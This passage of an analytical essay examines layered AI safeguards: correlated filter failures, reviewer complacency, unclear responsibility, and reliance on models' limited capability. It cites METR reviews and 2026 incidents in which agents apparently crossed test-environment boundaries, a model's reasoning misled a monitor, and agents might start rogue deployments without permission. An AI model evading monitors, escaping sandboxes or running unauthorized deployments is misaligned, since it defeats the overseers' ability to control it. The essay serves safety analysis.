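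Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some monitors and tests out of training, as Anthropic did with its evaluation of biased reasoning. Even a held-out test becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes.

Liability can lead a firm to buy both prevention and review, but what it buys depends partly on how much its safeguards' failures overlap. Suppose a firm expects $5 million in harm without safeguards. A filter that misses 10% of that harm reduces it to $500,000. Adding a second filter with the same miss rate would reduce it to $50,000 if the two filters' failures are independent, but only to $275,000 if their correlation is 0.5. If the second filter costs $300,000, it is worth buying in the first case, where it saves $450,000, but not in the second, where it saves $225,000.

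The firm will also decline to buy the independent filter if it expects to pay for only half of the harm. Liability therefore works best here when good records make claims likely to succeed and show which safeguards duplicate each other. Without such records, Shavell's case for using regulation alongside liability applies, since a regulator could still require the second safeguard.

### Complacency, cost and unclear responsibility

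An extra safeguard can make people less careful about the others. Suppose a filter misses 10% of violations and careful reviewers would miss 10% of those it lets through. If the reviewers come to trust the filter and miss 60% instead, 6% of violations escape both. This is better than the filter alone, but six times the 1% that the operator expects. If the filter's developers also relax its threshold because they trust the reviewers, and it starts missing 30%, then 18% escape both, which is more than the original filter missed on its own.

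The 2026 incidents fit this pattern but don't prove it. Anthropic and its contractor relied on a network boundary that neither had checked adequately, and OpenAI's responders allowed an evaluation to continue after an alert. Those decisions may have had other causes, such as deadlines or a belief that the agents were less capable than they were. Anthropic's experiment with permission requests is better evidence that attention fades, but it tested repeated requests, not the effect of adding another safeguard.

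Combining safeguards can also hide the failure of one of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on the company's own assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The gap affected its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A missing filter may produce no complaints, because the users it should have blocked won't report it.

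Regularly attempting forbidden actions can reveal such gaps. OpenAI is developing agents that attack its own research environments, along with programs that automatically check whether controls still work. It is also placing traps that should raise an alarm if an agent touches them. These checks need to test each safeguard separately, because the whole system can pass a test even when one safeguard is switched off.

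The delays and interference that safeguards cause matter more for some uses than for others. A bank can tolerate a short delay before a large payment, but a programmer may abandon an agent that keeps stopping for approval. In cybersecurity tests, a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the sandbox interferes less than one that blocks all hacking, because the tester can still measure the model's skill on the intended target.

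Responsibility can become unclear when different people run different safeguards. Anthropic and its contractor each had some reason to assume the other had secured the boundary of the test environment. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

OpenAI had a similar difficulty between its own teams, because the agents' behaviour didn't fit clearly under safety or security. Its new response plan will specify which teams must take part and who notifies affected parties. Even if each safeguard has an owner, someone also needs to be responsible for checking how the safeguards work together, preferably someone with the authority to stop a run.

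### When limited capability is one of the safeguards

A system may be safe partly because its model can't yet cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

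They found Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples withheld from the public version of Anthropic's report also made them believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. The review offers an informed judgement of Anthropic's argument but doesn't measure how often its safeguards fail.

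Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that argument partly on the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without detection. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic had already raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

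Several of these claims depend on the models' limited capability, so they are not fully separate layers of protection. A model that became much better at covert action could behave well in alignment tests, write innocent-looking reasoning for the monitors and leave little for reviewers to find. Growing capability would then raise the miss rates of several safeguards at once and make their failures more correlated. In the Mythos 5 replay, the model's reasoning misled a monitor even though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence.

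Limited capability has mattered in other METR assessments too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected the robustness they could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

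In a review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on outside evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to automate research in key fields. By November, Anthropic's models appeared closer to that capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

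Suppose a model would succeed in one in 1,000 attempts at a catastrophic act if nothing stopped it, and the combined safeguards miss 20% of attempts. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.02% per attempt. If a more capable model would succeed in one attempt in ten, the chance rises to 2%, even though the safeguards still miss 20% of attempts.

To bring the chance back to 0.02%, the safeguards together would have to miss no more than 0.2% of attempts. Two independent safeguards could achieve this if each missed about 4.5%. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, each could miss only about 0.4%. The companies' replays don't come close to establishing miss rates that low.

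Developers may not have long to make up the difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task AI models can complete, measured mainly in software work, was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a roughly tenfold increase in a year. Longer tasks don't translate directly into a greater ability to cause catastrophe, but an argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited needs new evidence for each new model.
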